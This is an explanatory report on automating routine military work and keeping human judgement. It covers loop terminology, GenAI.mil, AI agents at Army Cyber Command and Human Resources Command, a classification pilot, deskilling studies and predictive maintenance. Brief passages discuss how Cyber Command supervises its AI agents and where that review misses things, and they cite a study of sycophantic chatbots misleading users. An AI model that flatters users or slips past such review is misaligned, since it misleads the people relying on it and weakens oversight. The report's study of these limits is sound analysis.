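# Automating routine military tasks and the risks of removing human judgement

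## What routine military work is, and what it means to keep a human in the loop

Most of what an armed force does on an ordinary day is repetitive. Clerks write reports, mechanics look up faults in manuals, drivers take water and ammunition over the same few roads, and watch crews monitor radar screens on which almost nothing happens. Software and robots do a growing share of this work. People disagree about how much human judgement the work still needs once a machine does it, because some of these tasks end in the use of force.

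A routine task is one that people do often, by a known procedure, with a predictable normal outcome. These features also make a task easy to automate, because frequent work leaves records from which engineers can write rules or train a model, and a supervisor can check the result against the expected outcome. A task can be routine whether its stakes are low or high. A mechanic who changes a filter does routine work, and so does an analyst who checks that the coordinates on a target list match the building in a photograph. The mechanic's mistake wastes an afternoon, but the analyst's can kill the people in the wrong building.

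### Automation and autonomy

An automated machine follows a set procedure, so anyone who has read the procedure can predict from the machine's inputs what it will do. An autonomous machine chooses among actions to reach a goal, so its designer knows the goal and the limits but not each move in advance. For example, a cart that drives a surveyed track between two depots and stops when something blocks the way is automated, while one that receives only a destination and finds its own way around obstacles has some autonomy. An AI agent, which uses other software to carry out a task of several steps by itself, has more autonomy than either cart.

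Military writing uses "automated" and "autonomous" loosely. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* describes the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, as firing "autonomously". By the definitions above, the gun is automated, because fixed criteria such as a target's speed and heading determine what it shoots at.

A system can be called automated or autonomous whether or not a person can stop it. A landmine has no autonomy, yet no one can intervene between the footstep and the explosion. An AI agent may plan a job of forty steps and still wait for a person's approval before each one. A second set of terms, such as "in the loop", therefore describes the person's role.

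### In, on and out of the loop

The Phalanx gun can illustrate all three positions. It is a 20-millimetre Gatling gun with its own radar, and it is a ship's last defence against missiles that have got past everything else. Defense Industry Daily reports that it fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, with or without manual command.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. For example, on a ship, the radar detects an incoming missile, the computer calculates where to aim, and the console displays a recommendation to fire, but the gun does not fire until a sailor gives the command. If the sailor hesitates for too long, the missile hits the ship.

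With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The crew has switched the gun to automatic, and it fires at whatever meets its criteria. The sailor sits at the same console and can order the gun to hold fire. If the sailor stops paying attention, the gun keeps firing, whereas with a human in the loop it could not fire without the sailor's approval.

A human is out of the loop when nobody can step in before the system's action takes effect, either because the console is empty or because the sailor at it has no time. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in ten seconds, and one flying three times as fast covers that distance in just over three. In that time the sailor would have to notice the engagement, see that it was a mistake and stop it. The same gun on the same setting can therefore have a human on the loop against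 a slow drone and out of the loop against a fast missile. The US Navy deliberately accepted this. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, a Navy account of these guns, explains that they exist to respond automatically, faster than a human can react.

A person's place in the loop therefore depends on how much time they have and what they know, as well as on how the system is designed. A sailor who approves a shot at a mark on a screen is relying on the radar that made the mark. The problem is larger with decision-support systems, software that sorts information or recommends actions but leaves the decision to a person. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, argues that as such software does more of the ranking and filtering, the person turns from decision-maker into supervisor and chooses among options the software has already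 narrowed. The essay offers reasoning and no measurements, but the mechanism is hard to deny, because nobody can approve an option that never reached the list. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, refers to human judgement over the use of force rather than to loops, which leaves room for this difficulty.

### The tasks now passing to machines

Automation has gone much further in some kinds of routine work than in others. The figures need care because officials supply most of them and they count different things. Two reports from the same week of September 2026 disagree about how many people use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial chatbots. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, cites an official who said 1.7 million people had ever used it, while Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*,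 cites another official who gave a higher number for seven days alone. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, also reports the number of users for the US military's software for combining intelligence, proposing targets and planning strikes, which doesn't show how much each user relies on it. Access to Maven is still growing. The Marine Corps widened it across the service from 1 October, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*.

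Ukraine counts the supply and evacuation runs its ground robots make. The monthly totals in Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) come from DELTA, the Ukrainian military's digital combat system. Russia also sends robots on supply runs, but the figures for Russian robots are less reliable. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, compares the claim in the title with the Ukrainian General Staff's tally of 3,213 for the whole period since 2022.

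Other work is at an earlier stage. *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a trial in which soldiers use software to find the right passage of a repair manual. *How airmen working on C-130s are leading a ‘revolution’ in aircraft maintenance* (Roza, 2026) describes a tool that traces and forecasts faults in transport aircraft. For decades ships have carried guns that fire by themselves, but in September the Pentagon was still looking for AI that could pick out missile threats, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Army Cyber Command let AI agents into the Army's network only after practice in a closed test environment. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said at the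 October conference of the Association of the United States Army that so far none had strayed and that the command plans to loosen their limits gradually.

| Task | What the machine does | What the person still does | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff paperwork | Drafts, summarises and searches text | Sets the request, checks and signs the result | Harper: 1.7 million of 3 million US defence personnel have used GenAI.mil, about 500,000 of them nearly every day |
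| Maintenance | Finds repair steps; traces and forecasts faults from sensor data | Makes the repair; supervisors vet the reported fault | Lawrence: an Army pilot with 200 to 250 manuals. Roza: in use on C-130s and expanding |
| Supply | Carries loads forward and wounded soldiers back | Loads the robot, picks the run and usually steers from a distance | Meanwhile in Ukraine: 7,511 Ukrainian runs in January, 25,143 in August |
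| Video and radar watch | Marks objects and tracks; a ship's gun on automatic also fires | Judges what the mark is; approves or stops the shot | Kunstmann: most large modern warships carry a close-in defence system. Peck: AI for sorting missile threats still sought |
| Target-list checking | Combines intelligence and proposes targets | Checks the entry and decides on the strike | Harper: Maven users up from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September |
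| Flight safety | Predicts a crash into the ground, takes the controls, pulls up and hands them back | Flies the aircraft and can override the recovery | In service on US F-16, F-22 and F-35 fighters |
| Network defence | AI agents work as analysts on the Army's network | Checks each agent's work and retrains it before the next task | Lawrence: one Army task force, with a full team of agents mapped out |

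The supply row differs from the rest because the soldier, who steers the robot by video, is kept out of danger but still makes the judgements. In most of the other rows, the person is left to check or approve, which is easy nearly every time.

### The thousandth case

Suppose a procedure gives the right answer in 999 cases out of a thousand, though the true ratio differs from task to task. It fails in the remaining case because its author wrote it for foreseeable circumstances and included only the facts that seemed relevant. A supply track that was safe on every run last week may have a mine on it this morning. A fault code that has always meant a bad sensor may this time come from a chafed wire. The procedure can't detect the change because its inputs look the same as before. Even a manufacturer can fail to foresee such cases. Roza reports that the Air Force bought the C-130J in the belief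 that the aircraft could more or less diagnose itself, and that errors then came up which its maker, Lockheed Martin, could not predict.

One remedy is a filter that sends only unusual cases to a person, but it catches only the kinds somebody has thought of, such as a missing identification signal or a request for ten times the usual fuel. A filter is itself a procedure, so an exception becomes part of the routine once someone can write a test for it. The remaining exceptions pass the test and look ordinary. A commander can know that roughly one case in a thousand is of this kind and still be unable to identify it in advance.

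Using models that learn from examples instead of written rules changes where the difficulty lies but doesn't remove it. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) called the abilities of general-purpose AI "jagged" because the leading systems of early 2026 could answer expert questions in mathematics but failed at counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a basic error in a long piece of work. Specific failures like these go out of date quickly, but a supervisor's own sense of which cases are hard remains a poor guide to where the machine will go wrong.

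The harm done by exceptions depends on how many cases there are and how serious each one is. If one case in a thousand is an exception, Ukraine's 25,143 robot runs in August would include about 25. A Pentagon official said at the conference Harper covered that US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days of their 2026 campaign against Iran, which would include 13. An army can absorb the loss of 25 loads of water, but mistaken strikes are more serious. At the same rate, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 999 times in a thousand, and on most days that reviewer's record looks the same as a careful colleague's.

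### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of what this does to the person who remains is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is older than every system in the table except the ship's gun. Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate: watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

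Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator changes the state of a plant with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that after months of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, since people recall what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator just roused by an alarm has no time for this and must act on very little information. The machine hands over control when something is already wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

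Bainbridge also drew on wartime and post-war research on attention to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An alarm can replace the watch, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." She called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was given the job because it can decide faster and weigh more factors than a person. The operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If human judgement was too weak to make the decisions, it is unclear what standard the operator would use to judge them.

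She also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant once ran it by hand and rely on the skill they gained, which their successors never acquire. She therefore suggested that perhaps the final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest spending on training.

Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds, so her argument does not support putting a person in every loop. If engineers could not supply such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she opposed building the plant. Her reasoning favours the automatic ship's gun. For slower failures, she proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators. She added that no one can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies.

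Bainbridge's argument rests on reasoning and on other people's studies of industry, and it applies unevenly to armed forces. They routinely drill for rare events, which is close to the remedy she asked for. But a plant manager can often shut the process down, while a ship's crew cannot pause an attack, and an enemy tries to create situations the designer did not foresee. The most important factor is time. Bainbridge ended by observing that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, so her warnings about sudden takeover apply strongly to radar watch and very little to a staff officer with an hour to read a draft report, though that officer can still lose the ability to write one. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, revisited her list after three decades to examine how well designers had dealt with it.

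### Names for the errors

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have names for the failures Bainbridge described and for some others. The vigilance decrement is the tendency of people to detect a smaller share of what they are watching for as an uneventful watch goes on. Deskilling means losing a skill, or never gaining it, because a machine does the work through which people would practise it.

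Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can produce an error of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, as when a sailor fires at a friendly aircraft because the console recommended it. It can also produce an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when a sailor does nothing about an incoming missile because the screen shows no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right. A sailor who had three false alarms last week may hold fire when the console correctly warns of a missile.

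Whether relying on a system counts as automation bias depends on how accurate the system is, which makes the bias harder to diagnose than it sounds. Someone who follows a system that is right 999 times in a thousand, and is therefore wrong once, has not necessarily shown any bias. They have if they had other evidence, such as a radio call or a second sensor, and gave it less weight than it deserved. How often people do this is a question for experiments. Crews who are warned against trusting the machine may make fewer errors of commission but also reject more good advice.

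## Office and staff work: the Pentagon's GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the Pentagon emailed its whole workforce an invitation to try GenAI.mil, a chatbot site that opened with a government version of Google's Gemini. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that versions of ChatGPT and Grok were added the following August. The War Department (2025), as the Defense Department now calls itself, cleared the tools for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. It offered free training and promised far fewer hallucinations, the false statements that a language model generates in fluent prose. It based that promise on retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program searches a set of documents for relevant passages and the model writes its answer from them. This makes fabrication less likely, though the model can still use an outdated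 passage or misread the right one.

Before GenAI.mil launched, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported that the site passed a million users within two months, and on 12 June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it had 1.5 million. He explained the growth in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) by saying that people already used such tools at home but had lacked clear rules and a place to use them at work. Their managers also pushed them to use the site. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, described the leadership as "cattle-driving" everything into the system in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026).

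Michael said that the 1.5 million were using AI every day, which is hard to reconcile with the number of prompts. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) gives 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts by late May. That is 44 prompts per user in five and a half months, or roughly half a million prompts per working day across the department. Even the September estimate of 500,000 near-daily users, which Harper reported, implies either that use grew considerably between May and September or that many of those people send very few prompts.

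Most of the uses officials describe are modest. Michael's examples were a job description and an annual report to Congress. He said the report would take 200 hours of staff time by hand but takes five when someone loads the source papers and asks for a draft. In June the site took over GAMECHANGER, a search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) claims that the tool often cuts research from months to hours. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, reports that a task force also places technical experts in units such as the 82nd Airborne Division to rework their office routines. Outside routine office work, Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, describe an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base whose job was to build courses of action, the alternative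 plans a commander chooses from.

The savings figures are round numbers from officials. Glassman told DefenseScoop that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the savings, and compared measuring them to working out what Microsoft Word saved over the typewriter.

### One paper, from request to signature

Suppose a general wants four pages on whether the command can meet a new training requirement within its budget. The task goes to an action officer, the staff member who takes a piece of work through the bureaucracy. In *Automating the Action Officer* (2026), Samuel Canter, a civilian planner at the Pentagon who has done the job himself, divides such work into five stages: the requirement, its assignment to an office, analysis, the finished product and follow-through.

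The general, or someone on the general's behalf, makes the request. Software can prompt for a missing deadline or start a task that falls due every year, but Canter wants a named person to be responsible for it. Next, a secretariat decides which office should do the work. Canter expects software that has the organisation charts and regulations to do this better than a staff officer. Army Cyber Command's list includes a pilot of AI-powered task routing, according to the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*. A routing mistake delays the work by days, but the wrong office usually notices that the task isn't its own.

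The action officer then asks GenAI.mil for the regulations that apply, uploads them with the budget tables and last year's paper, and has a draft within minutes. The first real check is when she compares the draft with its sources. If the model has cited a regulation that the Army has since replaced, she will probably find out only if she opens the regulation. The draft then goes to the budget, training and legal offices for comment. People still review it there, but they are free to ask the same software to summarise the draft and suggest objections. Her supervisor reads it and the general signs it. Afterwards, an agent can collect progress updates into a status report.

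So the software now does much of the searching and most of the first draft, while people check and sign the work. Judging by Michael's figures, the new pace may leave them little time to check. If the report to Congress rests on 400 pages of source papers, a person who takes two minutes a page needs over thirteen hours to read them. A team that finishes in five hours has not read them all, so it must already know them or trust the draft. Training is also limited. Michael said in June that 50,000 people had signed up for it, about three per cent of the users he claimed, and that there was a waiting list.

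An error in a paper like this normally does little harm, because the budget office catches the wrong figure or the general asks about it. It does more harm when the document goes to Congress, because members don't have the source papers and may rely on the report when they vote on funding.

### Why the work has changed so little

Despite this activity, Canter finds that the typical action officer still makes charts, writes papers, gives briefings and coordinates across offices, as a predecessor did in 1996 or 1956. His claim and the user figures can both be true, because a chatbot shortens the drafting but a paper spends much of its time waiting in someone's inbox.

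Canter blames a mismatch between rigid procedures and problems that are unpredictable and poorly defined. He argues that agencies already have staffing dashboards and decision-support software but no shared idea of which steps to automate. Classified work is a further obstacle because it runs on networks with no outside connection, and Canter expects AI to arrive there later. Harper reports that Pentagon officials intend to put the leading commercial models on the secret and top-secret networks. That would remove the technical obstacle but leave the procedures unchanged.

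Canter illustrates the point with an order he once received to merge several streams of operational and intelligence reporting into a new decision-support tool by a fixed date. A department deputy had signed the memo days before leaving office and named no contact. Several offices passed it along, so it reached Canter weeks overdue. It called for original thought, depended on infrastructure that did not exist and demanded burdensome reports from senior executives, who opposed it. It also set detailed measures of progress but assigned no standing body to track them. Canter thinks software would have improved the routing and analysis, but the project would still have failed. In his view, too much automation would more likely have "digitally legitimized a bad idea."

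This is one insider's experience, and he chose the example, but it shows why hours saved on drafting are a poor measure of whether a staff has improved. Someone needed to refuse the order, or at least ask the deputy a question before he left.

### From chatbots to agents

Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text to the user, an agent also acts on the text it generates. In April, Glassman said that staff had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil in two weeks, and by June the CDAO counted hundreds of thousands. These are mostly aids that employees have tailored to their own tasks. Some larger projects use agents in the work of whole organisations, where it matters more who checks the output.

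The Army's Human Resources Command handles assignments, promotions, benefits and records. In August 2026 it became the department's first customer for a newly authorised set of commercial AI agents, according to the vendor's press release, *U.S. Army Human Resources Command Deploys Agentforce* (Salesforce, 2026). *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks* (Terrill, 2026) also attributes the news of the approval to Salesforce. The agents are to answer routine questions from 9.2 million soldiers, veterans and family members, find the relevant policy and summarise case histories. Complex matters, such as decisions on benefits, can go to human specialists, who "retain decision-making authority."

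Salesforce does not describe anyone approving the routine answers before soldiers read them. The command's staff could not review them all, because the company projects more than 55 million conversations a month at full scale and the command has a little over 3,000 analysts and personnel staff. Each of them would have to read about 18,000 conversations a month. The projection looks doubtful, since it amounts to six conversations a month for every person served, at a command that processes about 1,500 cases a day. DefenseScoop's *Salesforce previews plans to deliver newly authorized ‘AI agents’ across DOD* (2026) gives the same number as an estimate of what the command already handles.

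An analyst still decides those 1,500 daily cases, but will work from an automatic summary, which Salesforce presents as a way to avoid "manually reviewing lengthy case histories." If the summary omits the letter that proves a soldier applied on time, the analyst may reject a valid claim and see no reason to look further. The soldier could lose pay or a promotion. People harmed by mistakes in this kind of work have every reason to complain, which is a safeguard most military tasks lack. That safeguard fails when an agent wrongly tells a widow that she doesn't qualify for a benefit and she never applies.

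Army Cyber Command supervises its AI agents more closely. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of eight to ten soldiers and civilians, which trained its first agents within about 45 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. Each agent fills an existing human work role, such as data engineer or host analyst, who looks for signs of an intruder on individual computers. TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions* reports that an agent must qualify for its job before it goes on a mission, and that staff review its output before giving it more work. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank told AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, that the agent then works "with a human watching."

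The command's staff therefore approve the output, and Eubank says that no agent may accept risk on its own behalf. He calls the arrangement a "delicate dance" because the agents move so much faster than people. A reviewer can check the evidence for a reported intrusion and dismiss a false alarm, which takes some time. But when an agent misses a real intrusion, the reviewer has nothing to check, and a foreign service may go on reading the Army's mail for months. To find such misses, somebody has to plant intrusions and count how many the agents detect. The command also has agents for this kind of mock attack, but they may have the same blind spots as the agents they test if they share a design.

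### The classification pilot

Among these office tasks, mistakes in classification do the most harm. On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial, to start within six months, of an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment, or ACME. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes his memo. The present process is slow and prone to error. Hundreds of officials can make original classification decisions, which are first-time decisions that a piece of information is secret, and they record them with outdated software. The department also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, which would take one person more than a thousand years to review at 500 pages a day, 250 days a year.

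It is unclear who would approve the system's output. If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all original classification decisions in the department. That could mean a database of decisions that officials still make, or a system whose suggestions they approve with little scrutiny. Existing rules reserve the decision for specially designated officials. National guidance on AI and secrets from the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives (ISOO, 2026) covers which information employees may type into which kinds of AI system, but does not address an AI system that proposes the classification. An earlier plan was more explicit about the role of human reviewers. June 2024 slides for the Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB, 2024) distinguished between exemptions from release that software might predict and others that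 "will always require human review", where an algorithm would only give the reviewer context.

Information marked too high does not reach the allies or units that need it until somebody corrects the marking, while information marked too low can expose a weapon or a plan to an adversary, which cannot be undone. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that most information is probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much, and that automation could reduce mislabelling by people. He worried that the mistakes that do matter could come faster, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from many individually harmless releases. A human or machine that reviews one document at a time will miss that second risk. At one error in a thousand, a backlog of 140 million pages would still produce 140,000 wrong markings, with nothing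 to show which few were dangerous.

### What junior staff stop learning

All these checks depend on people who know the work well enough to question the result, and staff officers mostly learn it by doing it. A lieutenant who summarises forty reports in a page learns which units exaggerate, which figures never add up and what the commander will ask next. If a model writes the page, it may well be better, but the lieutenant will have learned less. Bainbridge had the same worry about the second generation of plant operators. In staff work, the loss would take longer to show because the colonels who now correct drafts learned to write them before chatbots existed.

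Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote about AI's effect on military judgement in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026). Defense One had made a similar case in March in *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*. Admiral Pierre Vandier, a senior NATO commander, told Defense One that people who use AI need to stay able to criticise what it shows them. A former US official who had worked on AI in combat thought that, given the rush, safeguards to protect that ability might not be in place.

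The studies behind the Defense One report mostly measure how people perform while using a chatbot, rather than whether they lose skills. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), the Wharton study, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers across three experiments. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be wrong on some puzzles. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Defense One describes people relying on AI even when they know it is wrong, but the study can't support that claim because it hid which answers were faulty. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), the Princeton study, asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule about numbers with a chatbot's help.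 People using an ordinary chatbot became more confident but rarely found the rule, while those who received unbiased examples found it about five times as often.

In a third paper, researchers from the Air Force Research Laboratory and the University of Southern California argue that language models make their users' writing and reasoning more alike. One of the researchers, Morteza Dehghani, told Defense One that this could discourage experienced analysts from using the intuitive methods that find rare exceptions. If he is right, the software weakens human checks in the cases where a routine procedure fails. But none of this research tests what people can still do without the AI after months of using it.

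A study from medicine comes closer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. They were experienced specialists, and the drop appeared within months. However, the study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

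*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 mostly junior software engineers learned an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted group averaged 50 per cent on a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and was not significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who only had it write the code, but participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

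The colonoscopy result applies best to military work in which people search images and someone can later count what they missed, such as watching drone video for objects. It is weak evidence about writing briefing papers. The programming result is more relevant to the lieutenant because it concerns beginners' understanding, but one session with a new library is very different from two years on a staff. Programmers also get quick feedback when their code fails to run. A staff officer whose paper rests on a bad assumption may never find out, which could make the loss in staff work worse and would certainly make it harder to see.

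### Whether the freed time goes to harder thinking

Officials reply that people learn nothing from drudgery and can put the hours to better use. Glassman says the time goes to training and other important tasks. Kendall Collins, who runs Salesforce's government business, says agents let people "focus on more important problems." The reply is right about tasks such as formatting a job description or finding the correct office for a memo, which software can do without harming anyone's judgement. It is weaker for tasks that only look like drudgery, such as reading forty reports that disagree.

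There is little evidence that people spend the time they save on harder thinking. Glassman's best example is a report to Congress from a short-handed team. He told them to do what they could with GenAI.mil, and a week later they called the result the best they had written in five years. That is the team's own judgement of one report, which he did not name. He also said that the department had lost many good people through a resignation programme, and that the war with Iran had added to the work of those who stayed. His account suggests that the software made up for missing colleagues and left no free time.

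Extra time also doesn't help if the drafts make hard choices look settled. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, argues that headquarters now most lack the willingness to say no, because AI produces plausible plans that hide where somebody has to choose. Canter recommends that officers work out the question unaided before using the software, preferably also to critique the plan. This gives up some of the speed but keeps the part of the job that trains judgement.

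The Pentagon could test the deskilling argument on its own staff fairly cheaply. Junior officers could write a few papers a year without AI, the office equivalent of Bainbridge's spells of manual control, and supervisors could compare the papers from one year's intake to the next. In March, Defense One found little evidence that the department was monitoring AI's effects on its users.

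## Repair and supply: maintenance software and robot supply runs

Repair and supply involve physical things, so people have more ways to check a machine's work than they do in an office, where a bad assumption in a staff paper may never be noticed. A mechanic can open a gearbox and look, a crew soon notices if one fails early, and a platoon knows whether its water arrived.

### From a sensor reading to a work order

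Armed forces have mostly replaced parts on a fixed schedule or after they broke. With predictive maintenance, they replace a part when data about that particular part suggest it will soon fail. Diana Maurer, a director at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told the Virginia television station 13News Now that in many cases the US military services were still waiting for things to break.

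In an invented example, a sensor on a helicopter's gearbox measures vibration, which increases as the gear teeth wear. It reads 4.0 millimetres per second after 500 flying hours, 4.4 after 520 and 4.8 after 540. Engineers use the records of earlier gearboxes, which tended to fail at a reading of about 8, to build a model of wear, a rule that relates the reading to the gearbox's condition. Vibration is rising by 0.02 per flying hour, so it would reach 8 in another 160 hours. Since wear often speeds up towards the end and no two gearboxes are identical, a well-designed program gives a range, such as 90 to 170 hours. The software then drafts a work order to replace the gearbox within 80 hours, ideally during an inspection that will ground the helicopter anyway, and a supervisor approves it.

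The model of wear is the hardest part to get right. A well-kept fleet has few failures to learn from, and a model built on data from helicopters in Alabama may give wrong forecasts for a unit in the desert, where sand gets into the machinery. Forecasts are also hard to check afterwards. If a mechanic replaces a gearbox at 600 hours, nobody finds out whether it would have failed at 700 unless a workshop strips it and measures the wear.

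### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a false alarm wastes 10 hours of work because a mechanic replaces a sound part. A missed failure, where the part breaks in use, leads to 400 hours of work because the helicopter lands far from its base and a team has to recover it. Replacing the part then saves work on average whenever its chance of failing before the next check exceeds about 2.4 per cent (10 divided by 410).

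Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 checks a year, and in 10 of them the gearbox is about to fail. Engineers can make the software sensitive, so that it raises an alarm at the first sign of wear, or strict, so that it raises one only on stronger evidence.

| Setting and response | Sound gearboxes replaced | Failures missed | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive; mechanics act on every alarm | 50 | 1 | 900 |
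| Strict; mechanics act on every alarm | 10 | 4 | 1,700 |
| Sensitive; mechanics ignore half the alarms at random | 25 | 5.5 on average | 2,450 |

The sensitive setting requires fewer hours of work if mechanics act on every alarm. But 50 of its 59 alarms are false, so mechanics will start to doubt the software. If they ignore half the alarms, the sensitive setting requires more hours than any other option in the table. Their doubt is an example of algorithm aversion, but it is understandable because any single alarm is probably false. An engineer who chooses the setting therefore has to predict how the mechanics will respond as well as how the gearbox will wear. If a missed failure could kill the crew, the comparison also needs a unit other than hours of work.

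### Twenty years of policy

Doing this sum for a real fleet requires counts of false alarms and missed failures. In December 2022 the American services generally had no measures of the results of predictive maintenance, according to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022). The Pentagon had issued an interim policy on predictive maintenance in 2002 and told the services to start using it in 2007. By 2022 they had pilot projects on some weapons but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. They were spending nearly $90 billion a year on maintaining weapon systems. Army and Navy officials gave examples, involving the Apache helicopter and the F/A-18 fighter, in which a forecast might have prevented an accident, but they acknowledged that their experience was limited.

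Some of the obstacles came from supply and personnel rules rather than software. A forecast is of little use if the supply system will not release a new part until the old one has broken, so the services had begun to let units order ahead. They had also obtained temporary exemptions from personnel policy so that mechanics could spend the hours they saved on repair backlogs elsewhere, a more definite plan for freed time than the Pentagon has offered its office staff.

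GAO made 16 recommendations, and by January 2026 the services had carried out nine. Six of the other seven are for the Army, Marine Corps or Air Force to set measurable goals for predictive maintenance or to monitor its results. The seventh is for the Marine Corps to produce a full plan. The Navy has met all four of its recommendations. It now compares scheduled with unscheduled repair hours per flying hour, among other measures, and tracks the results on a dashboard. The Army expects to have its first established programmes in fiscal year 2027. The Air Force planned to finish its goals by December 2025 and its monitoring rules by June 2026, but by January it had sent GAO no update. It is expanding its use of the C-130 tool that Roza described, though it had not yet shown GAO how it would judge such tools.

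### ALIS and the missing records

Forecasts also depend on accurate records, which the F-35 fighter's Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) often lacked. ALIS combines more than 65 applications for maintenance, spare parts, mission planning and training. For GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), auditors visited five of the ten American F-35 sites. Staff at all five said ALIS had become faster over the previous five years but its data were still unreliable.

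Some F-35 parts come with an electronic record of their history and remaining hours of life. Under F-35 policy, ALIS must hold the records for a jet's installed parts before the jet is clear to fly. If a mechanic fits a new pump correctly and tests it, but the pump arrived without its record, ALIS marks the jet as grounded, as it would if the pump had reached the end of its life. Staff at all five sites told GAO that records were frequently wrong, corrupt or missing, and that ALIS often grounded aircraft that mechanics knew were safe.

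One site had between 0 and 400 problems with records each week over six months of 2019. At another, 213 of the 263 spare parts that arrived in June 2018 had no electronic record, according to the Pentagon's inspector general, cited by GAO. When staff could not fix a record, they sent a request to the contractor, who sometimes took months to answer. One site lost 9,262 hours, or 9 per cent of possible flight hours, to unresolved requests in the year to September 2019, mainly because of part records. Another lost 2,200 hours in six months.

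Many mechanics stopped trusting ALIS and kept their own spreadsheets of inspection deadlines and aircraft performance. One site estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, the work of roughly three to five full-time people. An Air Force site had 20 people working full time on ALIS problems. Lieutenant General Eric Fick, who then ran the F-35 programme, told lawmakers that rebuilding a part's record by hand takes mechanics away from scheduled maintenance and makes human error more likely, according to DCMA, the Pentagon's contract management agency.

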